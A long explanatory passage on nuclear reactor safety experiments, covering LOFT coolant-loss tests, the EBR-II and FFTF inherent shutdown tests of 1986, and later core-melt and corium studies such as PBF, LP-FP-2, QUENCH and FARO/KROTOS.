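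The best evidence that the early rewetting was real came from thermocouples inside LOFT's fuel. In LP-02-6, an October 1983 test in which the rewetting happened again, some rods had thermocouples at the centre of their pellets and none on the surface. Their centres cooled at the same time and in the same way as those of rods with surface sensors. Water cooling only the surface sensors could not have cooled neighbouring rods that had none. The temperatures after the plunge also fit real cooling. If the cladding had stayed hot beneath a wet sensor, the reading would have risen rapidly once the sensor dried, as it did on a few rods in a later LOFT test. In LP-02-6 it rose slowly and stayed below the first peak.

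The rewetting was real, but the recorded peak temperatures were probably too low. In tests on nuclear rods in the Power Burst Facility, surface thermocouples delayed the drying of the rods and then helped to cool them, lowering the first peak by 101 to 115 °C. They also distorted the slower reflood stage. Yackle (1980), in *Assessment of the influence of surface thermocouples on the behavior of nuclear fuel rods*, found that rods with surface thermocouples generally rewetted 3 to 12 seconds early. Modro and colleagues, several of whom worked for laboratories with a stake in LOFT, accepted that the data needed correcting but had no agreed correction.

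Adding the full 115 °C correction to the peak temperature in LP-LB-1, the hottest of the four tests, gives 1,103 °C, still about 100 °C below the limit. This estimate is rough because the correction comes from another reactor, but it supports the conclusion that emergency cooling worked. *Intrinsic junction thermocouples for surface temperature* (2026) describes the same measurement problem in recent tests at Idaho's TREAT reactor, where surface sensors needed corrections of 100 °C or more.

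### Would a power station do the same?

Leach and Linebarger used the version of RELAP4 that had reproduced L2-2 to calculate whether the core of Zion, a four-loop commercial plant in Illinois, would rewet early. The calculated accident closely followed LOFT's, with slightly lower temperatures. They concluded that LOFT was a good model of a large plant and that licensing calculations were more pessimistic than previously thought.

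The argument is partly circular because the Zion curves came from a code tuned to LOFT. With that tuning, the code had just failed to predict rewetting in L2-3. A match between LOFT's measurements and a calculation for Zion shows that the code models the two reactors alike, but not that Zion would behave that way.

The physical argument is stronger. Rewetting depends on whether the intact pipes deliver more water than the break removes, and a plant with four inlet pipes still has three intact after one breaks. For their size, commercial plants also pump about twice as much water through the core as LOFT did in L2-3. In a December 1984 test, LOFT's operators started with about two and a half times the flow of L2-5, and the lower half of the core rewetted even with the flywheels disconnected. However, they had also scrammed the reactor a second before opening the break, which removed some of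 the stored heat. Modro and colleagues judged early rewetting highly likely in plants with four inlet pipes, uncertain in those with three and probably impossible in those with two.

None of this affected whether existing plants met the rules, because the 1973 regulations gave no credit for rewetting during blowdown. But LOFT changed the estimate of how much margin the rules contained.

### Small breaks and failed shutdowns

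L2-3 took place six weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, where water had escaped through a valve stuck open on top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The operators saw a high water level in that tank, thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps. LOFT's planning had dealt almost entirely with large breaks, but on 31 May 1979 its team opened the same kind of valve, with the reactor shut down, in a test called L3-0.

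The pressuriser gauge read full after 73 seconds and stayed there for more than 20 minutes, although steam had formed elsewhere in the system. The reading was partly false because the gauge did not correct for water temperature. The team held the data back for three weeks so that analysts could finish their calculations without seeing the results. All four computer codes calculated the pressure correctly while only steam was escaping through the valve. Three of them calculated the rest of the test, but none was accurate once water was escaping too. All four showed the water level in the pressuriser falling and then rising quickly, but two never showed it completely full.

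Later tests used small breaks with the reactor at power. Two tests in late 1980 compared stopping the main pumps immediately with leaving them on, a choice that operators at Three Mile Island had faced without such data. Leaving the pumps on kept the core cool for a time but also drove more water out of the break, so the core was worse off if they stopped later.

L2-5 also revealed another instrument problem, almost by accident. After the main test, the operators practised holding the water level just above the core, guided by temperatures measured above the core. The level fell into the core about 190 seconds after the break and the rods began to heat up again, but the thermometers the operators were watching did not show this until about 370 seconds. By then emergency water was already returning, and the core was fully wet by 430 seconds.

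In 1982 the team also ran two tests without a scram. In one they cut off the feedwater that carries heat away through the steam generator, and in the other they simulated a loss of outside power. As the cooling water warmed, it became less dense and slowed fewer neutrons, so the power dropped without the control rods. Valves limited the pressure. These tests showed that negative feedback could provide more time to respond in a complete pressurised-water system. They did not establish the peak pressure for every commercial design, because that depends on the size of the reactor's valves and the age of its fuel. In LOFT's last experiment, in July 1985, the team deliberately melted some of the reactor's fuel.

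### From fixed penalties to stated uncertainty

By the mid-1980s the NRC had a large body of evidence that its 1973 calculation rules overstated the temperatures. In September 1988 it changed the rules to allow best-estimate calculations with a stated uncertainty. Under NRC guidance, a 95% probability of staying within the limits is high enough.

An NRC team developed a procedure for this called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). The analysts choose one accident in one type of plant, rank the phenomena that matter and freeze the version of the code so that nobody can retune it. They compare the code with experiments, including LOFT's, to learn how large its errors tend to be. They then vary the uncertain inputs, such as the heat stored in the fuel, and combine the effects with the code's errors to get a range for the peak cladding temperature.

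Three of the LOFT comparisons can illustrate the arithmetic. The calculated peaks for L2-3, L2-5 and LP-LB-1 were off by +70, +5 and −60 °C, which gives an average error of +5 °C and a standard deviation of 65 °C. Suppose that a code with this record calculates a peak of 950 °C for a power station, and that uncertain inputs add a standard deviation of 75 °C. If the two sources of error are independent, then

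combined standard deviation = √(65² + 75²) ≈ 99 °C

For a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of outcomes lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations:

950 − 5 + 1.645 × 99 ≈ 1,108 °C

The plant would pass with 96 °C to spare. A real analysis needs far more than three comparisons, and they must all use the same code, whereas these used three different codes. It must also correct the measurements for errors the thermocouples introduce.

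The old method would have given this plant a single, higher temperature. The new one lets a regulator see the margin and ask where each part of it comes from. It also had commercial value for owners, because a plant whose output was restricted by its calculated cladding temperature could now apply to run at higher power. Owners therefore used some of the margin that LOFT had revealed to generate more electricity.

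In the 2000s, more than twenty years after the L2-5 test, teams in an international exercise estimated the uncertainty of their calculations for the test, and then did the same for the Zion plant. The organisers considered the methods mature enough for licensing, but warned that the quality of the results depended on each team's skill and its knowledge of its own code.

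## Full-power tests of reactors that shut themselves down

LOFT's operators showed in 1982 that warming water could bring down a small reactor's power without its control rods. Engineers at Argonne went further with Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled power plant in Idaho. On 3 April 1986 they cut off its cooling at full power in two ways and left the chain reaction to stop by itself. Singer, Planchon and colleagues wrote in *Decay Heat Removal and Dynamic Plant Testing at EBR-II* (1985) that, until recently, people had thought accidents of this kind would disrupt the core.

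### How a hot core loses reactivity

EBR-II ran from 1964 to 1994 and could produce 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 of electricity. It was a fast reactor, meaning that its core was designed with no material to slow the neutrons down. The core, the pumps and a heat exchanger sat in a tank of about 340 cubic metres of liquid sodium at 371 °C. Sodium boils at about 880 °C, so it stays liquid without high pressure, and a broken pipe cannot violently expel the coolant as it can in a water-cooled reactor. A second sodium loop carried heat from the tank to the steam generators.

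Many neutrons escape from a small fast core. When the core heats up, it expands, more neutrons escape, and reactivity falls. Going from zero to full power reduced EBR-II's reactivity by about 30 cents. *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests* (Planchon, Singer and colleagues, 1985) attributes about half of this loss to the expansion of sodium and steel, a quarter to the expansion of the fuel, and a quarter to the lengthening of the control rods and their shafts.

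Chang, Mohr and colleagues (1987), in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*, treat the feedback as a sum of three terms. Let P be the power and F the flow of sodium through the core, both as fractions of their full values, and let ΔT be the rise in the temperature of the sodium entering the core. Then

change in reactivity = −A(P − 1) − B(P/F − 1) − CΔT

A covers effects that depend only on power, mainly the effect of the fuel being hotter than the sodium around it. B covers effects that depend on how much the sodium warms as it crosses the core, which is proportional to P/F. C covers effects of the sodium's temperature at the core inlet. The 30 cents is the sum of A and B.

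Suppose the pumps stop while the inlet temperature stays the same. Power falls towards zero, and the reactor settles when the terms cancel:

P/F = 1 + A/B

Chang and colleagues put A/B for EBR-II between 0.1 and 0.25. The sodium normally warmed by about 100 °C as it passed through the core, so after the accident it should eventually warm by only 110 to 125 °C. At first it warms by more than this, because the flow drops faster than the power.

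The fuel matters because it affects the size of A. Metal conducts heat well, so EBR-II's fuel ran only a little hotter than the sodium and A was small. Oxide fuel runs much hotter inside, so it cools a long way when the power drops. The Doppler effect, which restrains a power excursion as the fuel heats up, adds reactivity as the fuel cools, and the sodium must get hotter to cancel it. In a hypothetical case where A was twice B, the sodium would settle at three times its normal temperature rise.

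### The loss-of-heat-sink estimate

The other accident leaves the main pumps running but stops the second loop from taking heat out of the tank. Flow stays at its full value, the incoming sodium warms, and fission power reaches zero when

CΔT = A + B

Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, give A + B as 0.30 dollars and C as 0.0022 dollars per °C. Those figures make ΔT 136 °C, yet the paper puts it at about 42 °C. The printed value of C is a slip in converting units. The paper also gives C as 0.004 dollars per °F, and since a degree Celsius is 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, this is 0.0072 dollars per °C:

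ΔT = 0.30/0.0072 ≈ 42 °C

Chang and colleagues use about 0.007 dollars per °C, which confirms the correction.

There is also plenty of time, because at 60 megawatts the sodium in the tank warms by about one degree every six seconds. Even if the power did not fall, the sodium would take more than four minutes to warm by 42 °C.

### Twelve years of smaller tests

Argonne had been testing EBR-II's cooling since 1974. In one early test, the operators stopped the last pump shortly after shutting the reactor down, to see whether hot sodium rising through the core would carry off the decay heat. They cut the test short because thermocouples showed a temperature above the permitted maximum, although the core temperature had already peaked. They repeated the test in June 1984 with better instruments, and the sodium peaked at 520 °C.

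That month's tests ran in order of increasing severity. In the most severe of the natural-circulation tests, on 20 June, the operators scrammed the reactor from full power and cut the electricity to every sodium pump at the same moment. The peak temperature agreed well with the prediction.

They then disturbed the running reactor slightly without moving the control rods. When they raised the flow by about 30%, power rose by about 25%. When they let the incoming sodium warm by 11 °C, power fell so far that the temperature at the top of the core dropped by about 56 °C. These mild tests measured the coefficients that would determine the outcome of the severe ones.

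The computer model had one persistent fault: at very low flow, after temperatures had peaked, it calculated too much flow and too little heat. Chang, Mohr and colleagues (1985), in *Experimental and Analytical Study of Loss-of-Flow Transients in EBR-II*, varied several assumptions but could not find the cause. The team went ahead anyway, which seems reasonable because the model was good up to the peak and later temperatures were lower.

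Next came nineteen loss-of-flow tests without scram. The first six, in May 1985, started at 16.7% power and 19% flow. A selection shows how the programme progressed:

| Test | Starting power | Starting flow | Time for main pumps to stop | Predicted hottest cladding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 16.7% | 19% | 85 s | 613 °C |
| 32 | 16.7% | 19% | 19 s | 679 °C |
| 34 | 50% | 100% | 300 s | 593 °C |
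| 37 | 100% | 100% | 600 s | 604 °C |
| 39 | 100% | 100% | 300 s | 672 °C |
| 43 | 70% | 100% | 95 s | 713 °C |
| 44 | 90% | 100% | 95 s | 774 °C |
| 45 | 100% | 100% | 95 s | 802 °C |

(The predictions include an allowance for uncertainty.)

Temperatures in the low-power tests were not especially low, because so little sodium was flowing. The tests were useful for checking the model. After each one, the team compared the measured temperatures with the predictions, and sometimes ran more calculations to explain a difference before moving on. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* describes the agreement in the May 1985 tests as good.

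The table also shows that, at full power, letting the pumps slow down over 600 seconds instead of 300 lowers the predicted peak temperature by 68 °C. After a real power failure, EBR-II's pumps used to stop in about a minute. The team rebuilt the controls so that the heavy motor-generator sets stayed connected and kept the pumps turning for about 95 seconds. Planchon and colleagues wrote that the old controllers could not have done this. So when EBR-II passed the final test, it differed slightly from the reactor Argonne had been running for twenty years.

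### What stood behind the test

The operators kept EBR-II's shutdown systems in service, contrary to a popular account from Idaho National Laboratory. They bypassed the two trips that would have ended a loss-of-flow test at once, one for low flow and one for high temperature at the outlets of the fuel assemblies. In their place they switched on a special scram that used thermocouples inside an instrumented fuel assembly. Any two of four signals would trigger it. A key switch controlled the change, so that nobody could run the plant normally with the usual trips bypassed. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) confirms that the rods could still drop.

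The analysts also considered what would happen if something else failed at the worst moment of each test. They were most worried about a control rod slowly moving out of the core, because this could overpower the feedback and the normal protection would not have caught it. The special scram might have caught it, but the team chose to rule out the failure by cutting power to the rod-drive motors. The motors could then no longer raise a rod, but a scram would still work.

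For the tests with the least margin, a computer compared the pumps' speed with the intended slowdown curve and would drop one control rod if they slowed too quickly. This monitor protected the fuel so that the team could repeat the test after a pump fault, and nobody counted it as safety equipment.

The fuel needed a new temperature limit. At about 715 °C, uranium and steel begin to form a liquid alloy that attacks the cladding, and the predicted temperatures for tests 44 and 45 were well above that. The team heated fuel in furnaces to measure how long it lasted at each temperature. They then ran a test assembly hot inside EBR-II until its cladding failed, which released some fission gas but did no other harm. *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (Sackett, 1996) describes a similar test in which an assembly ran at up to 800 °C for about 42 minutes before a heavily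 used pin failed. EBR-II's engineers therefore found the failure threshold in a single fuel assembly before the whole core came near it, whereas SPERT's had found theirs by blowing up the reactor.

Operators and analysts wrote step-by-step procedures that stated the limits for each test and what to do if a reading exceeded a limit, and they rehearsed the procedures by walking through the plant. Just before the final tests, they repeated the small disturbances to check that the core as loaded still had the feedback assumed in the predictions.

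### 3 April 1986

In the first test, EBR-II was producing 60 megawatts when the operators cut the power to the main pumps and to the second sodium loop. A small auxiliary pump kept running on its battery, as it would in a real blackout. Temperatures rose for about 90 seconds and then fell as the fission power died away. The team found no damage, and the hottest sodium was later calculated at roughly 680 °C, about 200 °C below its boiling point.

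In the second test they stopped the flow in the second loop and blocked the automatic opening of the emergency coolers. The incoming sodium levelled off about 45 °C above its starting temperature, compared with an estimated 42 °C, and fission power approached zero. The sodium leaving the core never got hotter than it was at the start. Sackett later wrote that the operators had bypassed the reactor trips for this test too. The 1987 paper, which is the better source because the people who ran the test wrote it, reports that the normal trips still provided protection.

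Kotek (2016) recalls in *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II Heat Removal Tests* that this striking result came three weeks before Chernobyl but soon received little attention.

### Can a test prove inherent safety?

Planchon and colleagues concluded from the tests that inherent safety could be proved directly, which critics had said nobody could do "for fear of serious damage to the reactor". They also concluded that mild disturbances predicted the results of the severe tests very reliably.

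They were right about these two accidents in this reactor. Because a whole power plant lost its cooling at full power, with no scaling and no electric heaters in place of fuel, the results need less interpretation than most in reactor safety.

But the test was acceptable only because there was already good reason to expect it to succeed, and because a scram was ready in case it failed. An engineer with serious doubts about a reactor could not run it. If the special scram had tripped, the team would have learned that the feedback was too weak, but not what would have happened without the scram. The method can therefore confirm that a design is safe, but not show how a dangerous one would behave in an accident. In the journal version of the paper, Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1988) make the more modest claim that the tests demonstrated "some of the inherent safety features" of such a reactor.

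The demonstration was narrow. According to the team's own analysis, if both pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, feedback alone would not have kept temperatures within limits, and the reactor would have needed its scram. The tests also did not cover a control rod being pulled out at power. Chang and colleagues listed that as work still to do, and suggested designing cores whose rods hold too little reactivity to do harm. In a later test of a sudden rise in cooling, operators raised the flow from 32% to 100% in 20 seconds. Power rose almost in step, leaving the sodium slightly cooler than before.

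Expansion may do less to shut down a larger core, because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Planchon and colleagues cite calculations in which large reactors with metal fuel behave much as EBR-II did, but expected oxide cores to do much less well.

### Rapsodie, the Fast Flux Test Facility and HTR-PM

| Reactor | Coolant and fuel | Year | Highest power tested | Main passive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
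| Rapsodie, France | Sodium, oxide | 1983 | 21 MW, about half power | Expansion of the sodium |
| EBR-II, United States | Sodium, metal | 1986 | 60 MW, full power | Expansion of the core |
| Fast Flux Test Facility, United States | Sodium, oxide | 1986 | 200 MW, half power | Gas-filled tubes |
| HTR-PM, China | Helium, coated particles in graphite | 2023 | 200 MW per module, 80% power | Heat loss through the vessel |

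Two of these reactors survived a loss of flow with oxide fuel. *Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (Wootan, Omberg and colleagues, 2017) explains why this does not contradict the argument for metal fuel. Rapsodie's fuel contained so much uranium-235 that it had no appreciable Doppler effect, so it gave back little reactivity as it cooled. Rapsodie also had no pump running at the end of its test, whereas EBR-II's auxiliary pump maintained about 4% of the flow. Without that pump, EBR-II's sodium would have been about 28 °C hotter.

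The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) in Washington state was much larger, at 400 megawatts. Its engineers placed nine gas expansion modules around the core to help the reactor shut itself down. Each module is a tube closed at the top and open at the bottom. While the pumps run, their pressure pushes sodium up the tube, where it reflects neutrons back into the core. When the pumps stop, the trapped gas expands and drives the sodium down, so more neutrons escape.

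*Passive Safety Testing at the Fast Flux Test Facility* (Lucoff, 1987) reports that the nine modules together remove $1.31 of reactivity, more than four times the 30 cents that EBR-II had to overcome. The operators ran 13 loss-of-flow tests without scram, working up from 10% power to 50%. In the hardest test, with no pumps running, the sodium leaving the hottest assembly peaked at about 510 °C. A later calculation came within 22 °C of that peak but placed it about 40 seconds too late.

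These were in effect tests of the modules. Lucoff acknowledged that the modules had overwhelmed the core's own feedback and asked for further tests without them. When FFTF's operators loaded fuel of a different design in 1987, the feedback from fuel temperature fell by 19%. A successful test therefore applies only to the core that was tested, and a plant changes its core every time it refuels.

China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong, works on another principle. Each of its two modules produces 250 megawatts from a bed of graphite balls containing tiny coated fuel particles. The bed generates only about 3 megawatts per cubic metre, compared with about 100 in a pressurised-water reactor, and the fuel should retain its fission products up to about 1,600 °C. In August and September 2023 the operators cut off the cooling of each module in turn while it was running at 200 megawatts. Heat escaped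 through the graphite and the vessel wall, and temperatures stabilised within about 35 hours without emergency cooling. This is the best evidence so far that a commercial-scale reactor can shed its decay heat unaided. It is weak evidence about sodium-cooled reactors, whose cores produce far more power per cubic metre.

### Using the results in new reactors

Two American companies are now developing sodium-cooled plants with metal fuel. Oklo, which broke ground in Idaho in September 2025, bases its Aurora design on EBR-II. TerraPower's Natrium plant in Wyoming is to produce 840 megawatts of heat, 14 times as much as EBR-II on the day of the tests.

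Neither company can rely on the 1986 tests alone to show that its design is safe. They use the old results mainly to check the computer codes that calculate accidents in the new designs, as LOFT's results were used for water-cooled plants. The manual for SAS4A/SASSYS-1, Argonne's code for sodium-cooled reactors, cites the EBR-II tests in its references, and Sumner and Wei prepared the loss-of-flow data so that teams in other countries could test their own codes. The record is incomplete because no detailed power history survives for the days before the test and one pump has no discharge pressure reading.

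Tests on the new plants could also provide evidence. Planchon and colleagues recommended running the mild disturbance tests on each new design. Lucoff wanted to use them as routine checks, so that operators could confirm a core's feedback without regularly cutting off its cooling at power.

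## Core melt experiments without a reactor meltdown

EBR-II's operators could cut off its cooling because they had good reason to think the fuel would survive. To study what happens when fuel fails, engineers melt small amounts of it in equipment that can hold the debris. No single experiment has followed a core from the first overheated rod to molten fuel on a concrete floor. Each covers a few stages, and engineers use computer codes to connect the stages.

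If a core stays dry, its zirconium cladding reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and heat. The control rods and cladding then melt, and the molten metal dissolves some of the fuel. The resulting corium runs down, freezes on cooler metal and may melt again. It can collect at the bottom of the steel reactor vessel and break through into water or onto concrete, and fission products escape throughout the process.

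| Experiments | Period | What the team heated | Heat source | Highest temperature (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Burst Facility, United States | 1982–1985 | 28–32 fuel rods, 0.9–1 m long | Fission | 2,500 °C |
| LOFT LP-FP-2, United States | 1985 | 100 fuel rods, 1.7 m long | Decay heat | 2,850 °C |
| CORA, Germany | 1986–1993 | Rods with uranium oxide pellets | Electricity | 2,000 °C |
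| QUENCH, Germany | Since 1997 | 21–31 rods with zirconium oxide pellets | Electricity | 2,100 °C or more |
| Phébus FP, France | 1993–2004 | About 20 fuel rods, 1 m long, or a bed of debris | Fission | 2,500 °C |
| FARO and KROTOS, Italy | 1990s | From 3 kg to over 100 kg of corium | Furnace | Above 2,500 °C |
| MACE, United States | 1990s | Up to 2 tonnes of corium | Electricity | 2,000 °C |

### How a bundle of fuel rods melts

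Engineers at Idaho's Power Burst Facility (PBF) wrecked four bundles of fuel in a series of tests. *Power Burst Facility (PBF) Severe Fuel Damage Test 1-4 Test Results Report* (Petti, Martinson and colleagues, 1989) describes the last test, in February 1985. The bundle held 26 used fuel rods, two fresh ones with instruments, and four control rods made of silver, indium and cadmium. The team cut the water supply to 0.6 grams a second, so that the bundle slowly boiled dry, and raised the bundle's fission power to 27 kilowatts.

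The temperature at first rose by about a third of a degree a second. Above about 1,300 °C, heat from the oxidising cladding made it rise faster, and the rate had reached 10 degrees a second when the thermocouples failed at around 1,600 °C. The team therefore had to infer from the debris that the temperature had peaked at 2,500 °C or more.

The control rod alloy melted at about 850 °C, its steel casing at 1,430 °C and the zirconium alloy at 1,930 °C. Uranium oxide alone melts only above 2,800 °C, but molten zirconium dissolves it at lower temperatures, and about 18% of the fuel became liquid. When the team cut the bundle open, they found metal frozen around the lowest spacer grid, a frame that holds the rods apart. A ceramic mixture of fuel and cladding lay above it, with a heap of loose fuel fragments at the top. Thin, alternating layers of metal and oxide low in the bundle suggested that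 the melt had come down in many small flows, 5 to 60 seconds apart, rather than all at once.

The test produced 86 grams of hydrogen, equivalent to oxidising 32% of the zirconium that got hot. Steam was scarce, and the lower part of the bundle used up nearly all of it for most of the hot period.

Heating by fission let the team use real fuel and control the power precisely, but operators cannot shut off decay heat in an accident. A narrow fuel bundle also loses heat through its sides, so its melt freezes sooner than melt in the middle of a full core.

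### Why late water can produce more hydrogen

LP-FP-2, the last LOFT test, was the largest of the tests with real fuel rods. On 9 July 1985, the team ran it with a new central fuel assembly of 100 rods, which contained more than twice as much uranium-235 as the fuel around them. An insulating wall around the rods protected the rest of the core. The team simulated a broken pipe in the emergency cooling system and let decay heat damage the rods. In *Summary of Important Results and SCDAP/RELAP5 Analysis* (1994), Coryell and colleagues report that the cladding passed 1,800 °C about 25 minutes after the scram. Four minutes later the wall reached its temperature limit, and the operators flooded the core.

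The ordinary fuel cooled almost at once, but the damaged bundle got hotter. It passed 2,840 °C, enough to melt uranium oxide, and parts of it stayed hot for several minutes. The bundle gave off 1,024 ± 364 grams of hydrogen, and 58% of its zirconium oxidised. The oxidation continued even though frozen melt had blocked up to 78% of the flow area and steam could easily go around the bundle.

About 205 grams of the hydrogen had reached a collection tank before the operators closed the line to it. The other 819 grams stayed in the reactor's cooling system. Some of those 819 grams may have formed before the flooding, which may be why Coryell and colleagues attribute 80% of the hydrogen to the flooding in one passage and about 60% in another. Even by the lower figure, the flooding, which was meant to end the accident, produced most of the hydrogen.

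The chemistry explains how water can heat a core. Each gram of hydrogen means that about 23 grams of zirconium have oxidised, releasing roughly 145 kilojoules. In QUENCH-15, a later test in Karlsruhe, hydrogen production briefly reached 1.83 grams a second:

1.83 g/s × 145 kJ/g ≈ 265 kilowatts

The electric heaters in tests of this kind supplied at most about 18 kilowatts. Flooding brings fresh steam to the hot metal, and the two react and release heat. The temperature rises until the water removes heat faster than the reaction produces it.

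The CORA team, also in Karlsruhe, saw this in all three of their flooded bundles, even with the electricity switched off. They built QUENCH as a successor to find out when it happens. *Experimental program QUENCH at KIT on core degradation during reflooding* describes the bundles, whose rods are 2.5 metres long. Stuckert, Große and Steinbrück (2019), in *25 years QUENCH program*, list the results of 21 severe-accident tests, including these:

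| Test | Temperature when cooling began | Hydrogen before cooling | Hydrogen during cooling | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUENCH-06 | 1,790 °C | 32 g | 4 g | Oxidised beforehand |
| QUENCH-02 | 2,130 °C | 20 g | 140 g | Not oxidised beforehand, much melt |
| QUENCH-11 | 1,770 °C | 9 g | 132 g | Slow flooding, much melt |
| QUENCH-08 | 1,820 °C | 46 g | 38 g | Cooled by steam |
| QUENCH-07 | 1,830 °C | 66 g | 120 g | As QUENCH-08, with a boron carbide control rod |
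| QUENCH-19 | 1,470 °C | 8.8 g | 0.5 g | Cladding of iron, chromium and aluminium |

QUENCH-06 and QUENCH-11 were almost equally hot when the water arrived, but one produced 33 times as much hydrogen as the other during cooling, so the effect of adding water does not depend on temperature alone. Stuckert and colleagues identify six conditions that raise hydrogen production: too little water, a flaking oxide layer, a shortage of steam beforehand, earlier contact with air, melt outside the cladding, and boron carbide, which helps steel and zirconium melt early. Where none of these applies, flooding can be harmless. In Hungary, Hózer, Maróti and colleagues, in *CODEX-3/1 and CODEX-3/2 Experiments*, cooled a seven-rod bundle from 1,150 °C and then from 1,500 °C after oxidising it. To their surprise, the temperature and the amount of hydrogen rose very little.

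Adding water is still the main way to end such an accident. These findings are a reason to add it early and in large amounts, and to plan for the hydrogen.

Specialists are less sure why LP-FP-2's bundle reacted so strongly. One explanation is that cold water shattered the oxide on the rods and exposed fresh metal. When Coryell and colleagues added shattering to their computer code, the simulated bundle still cooled too quickly. The simulation produced a runaway reaction, and about 980 grams of hydrogen, only when they assumed that all the oxide shattered at once. In *Evaluation on Reactor Core Degradation and Relocation at Severe Accident*, Nishida, Takanami and colleagues also had to assume that oxide peeled off to bring a different code close to the measurements. As with LOFT's early cooling tests, such after-the-fact fits are weak evidence.

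In the QUENCH tests, however, cracks in thick oxide accounted for only a few percent of the hydrogen, while tests with much exposed melt produced a great deal. Flaking did matter in QUENCH-12, where a Russian alloy shed its oxide and produced 24 grams of hydrogen during flooding, compared with 6 and 7 grams for two Western alloys. LP-FP-2 had both melt and a shortage of steam, so oxidising melt probably contributed much of its hydrogen, but nobody has separated the two causes.

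Electric heating introduces its own errors. QUENCH's zirconium oxide pellets contain no uranium and release no fission products or decay heat, so a bundle is easier to cool once the power is off. The apparatus can also oxidise, adding to the hydrogen produced. Of about 140 grams of hydrogen in QUENCH-11, some 51 grams came from melt and from parts such as the heaters, electrodes and the outside of the surrounding wall, so scaling up the total to a power station would overstate the danger.

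### What Three Mile Island's core looked like

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island's second reactor provided a full-size comparison for the experiments. Crews examining the core later found a cavity about 1.5 metres deep above a bed of loose debris. The debris lay on top of a once-molten mass inside a partly metallic crust. At least 45% of the core, or 62 tonnes, had melted.

The PBF and LP-FP-2 bundles had the same layers as the accident core, with metal at the bottom, ceramic above it and rubble on top. The core had nearly 40,000 rod positions, against 32 in a PBF bundle, and the experiments differed from the accident in pressure, steam supply and heating. Finding the same layers under such different conditions is strong evidence that small bundles show the early stages correctly. Adding water late also seems to have had a similar effect in the experiments and the accident. An analysis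 of the pressure record, cited by Coryell and colleagues, suggests that up to 32% of the accident's hydrogen may have formed when operators restarted a coolant pump.

But LP-FP-2's bundle stayed above about 1,830 °C for only four and a half minutes, while the damaged reactor core stayed above that temperature for an hour. The bundles produced small lumps of ceramic, whereas the reactor produced a pool of many tonnes, so the tests could not show what happens after such a pool forms.

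In the reactor, about 19 tonnes of melt ran down onto the bottom of the vessel. *Reactor vessel lower head integrity* reports a hot spot about a metre across on the inner surface. The steel there reached roughly 1,100 °C while the vessel was still under high pressure. Calculations indicated that the vessel should have failed, but it held. The leading explanation is that water in the bottom of the vessel cooled the debris and the steel faster than the models predicted, perhaps by seeping into cracks or into a gap between the debris and the steel.

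In the 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico heated and pressurised model vessel bottoms, about a fifth of full size, until they tore. The tests measured how the hot steel failed. Because they used electric heaters instead of corium, they could not show how well water would have cooled the real debris. One vessel's survival shows that the calculations omitted or underestimated something that helped, but it does not establish that the next vessel would survive.

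### Corium in water and on concrete

If the vessel fails, the melt may fall into water, where it can either break into droplets and cool safely or cause a steam explosion like the one that probably destroyed SPERT-I. A European Union laboratory in Italy studied both outcomes. Its FARO rig poured about ten times more corium into water than earlier cooling tests had, according to OECD NEA's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects*. In several tests, part of the melt broke up and cooled on the way down, while the rest reached the bottom still liquid and froze there as a cake.

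KROTOS, a smaller rig, was used mainly to study explosions. *FCI experiments in the corium/water system* describes tests in which the team poured 3 kilograms of corium, four-fifths uranium oxide and one-fifth zirconium oxide, into a column of water up to 1.25 metres deep. The team also used molten aluminium oxide, a common stand-in for corium because it contains no uranium. *Status of the FARO/KROTOS melt-coolant interactions tests* reports that aluminium oxide exploded spontaneously in cold water under all the conditions tested in one series. Corium needed an external trigger, such as a sudden pressure pulse, and its explosions were weaker.

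Safety studies based on aluminium oxide alone would therefore have exaggerated the hazard. Researchers have suggested that the difference arises because liquid aluminium oxide dissolves some of the water or forms an unstable crystal as it cools. The corium tests suggest that a spontaneous explosion is unlikely for the composition tested, but they used narrow tubes. Several tonnes falling into a deep pool could mix differently, and corium that contains unoxidised metal has another source of heat.

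Melt that lands on concrete decomposes it, releasing gas and sinking into the floor. At Argonne, the MACE team flooded such melts from above to see whether water would stop them. The melts weighed up to two tonnes, according to the *OECD MCCI project final report, February 28, 2006* (2006). Corium tests outside a reactor normally use depleted uranium, which has the right chemistry but almost no fission products, so an electric current has to replace the decay heat. The current may heat the melt less evenly than decay heat would.

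Water cooled the melts, but the tests did not prove that it would always solidify them completely. This was partly due to the apparatus, because a crust formed on top of the melt and stuck to the walls of the test section. As the melt sank, the crust could stay in place and keep water away from it. In a reactor building the floor is several metres wide, and a crust might be too weak to span it. *OECD MCCI Project Small-Scale Water Ingression and Crust Strength Tests (SSWICS) SSWICS-10* belongs to a follow-up series that measured how strong such crusts are and how fast water seeps into them. Analysts can use those two properties to estimate how a wide crust would behave without making one.

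The follow-up programme also found that water cools the melt less well as the melt absorbs more concrete, so early flooding works best (OECD NEA). The silica-rich concrete common in Europe and the limestone concrete common in the United States eroded at appreciably different rates, so results from one country's concrete may not apply in another.

### Following iodine through a small containment

For people near a plant, the most important result of a core melt is how much radioactive iodine and caesium escapes. In the French Phébus FP programme, engineers melted fuel in a test reactor and used steam to carry the released material through a model cooling circuit into a miniature containment. Four tests used a bundle of fuel rods with a control rod, and one used a bed of broken fuel and oxidised cladding.

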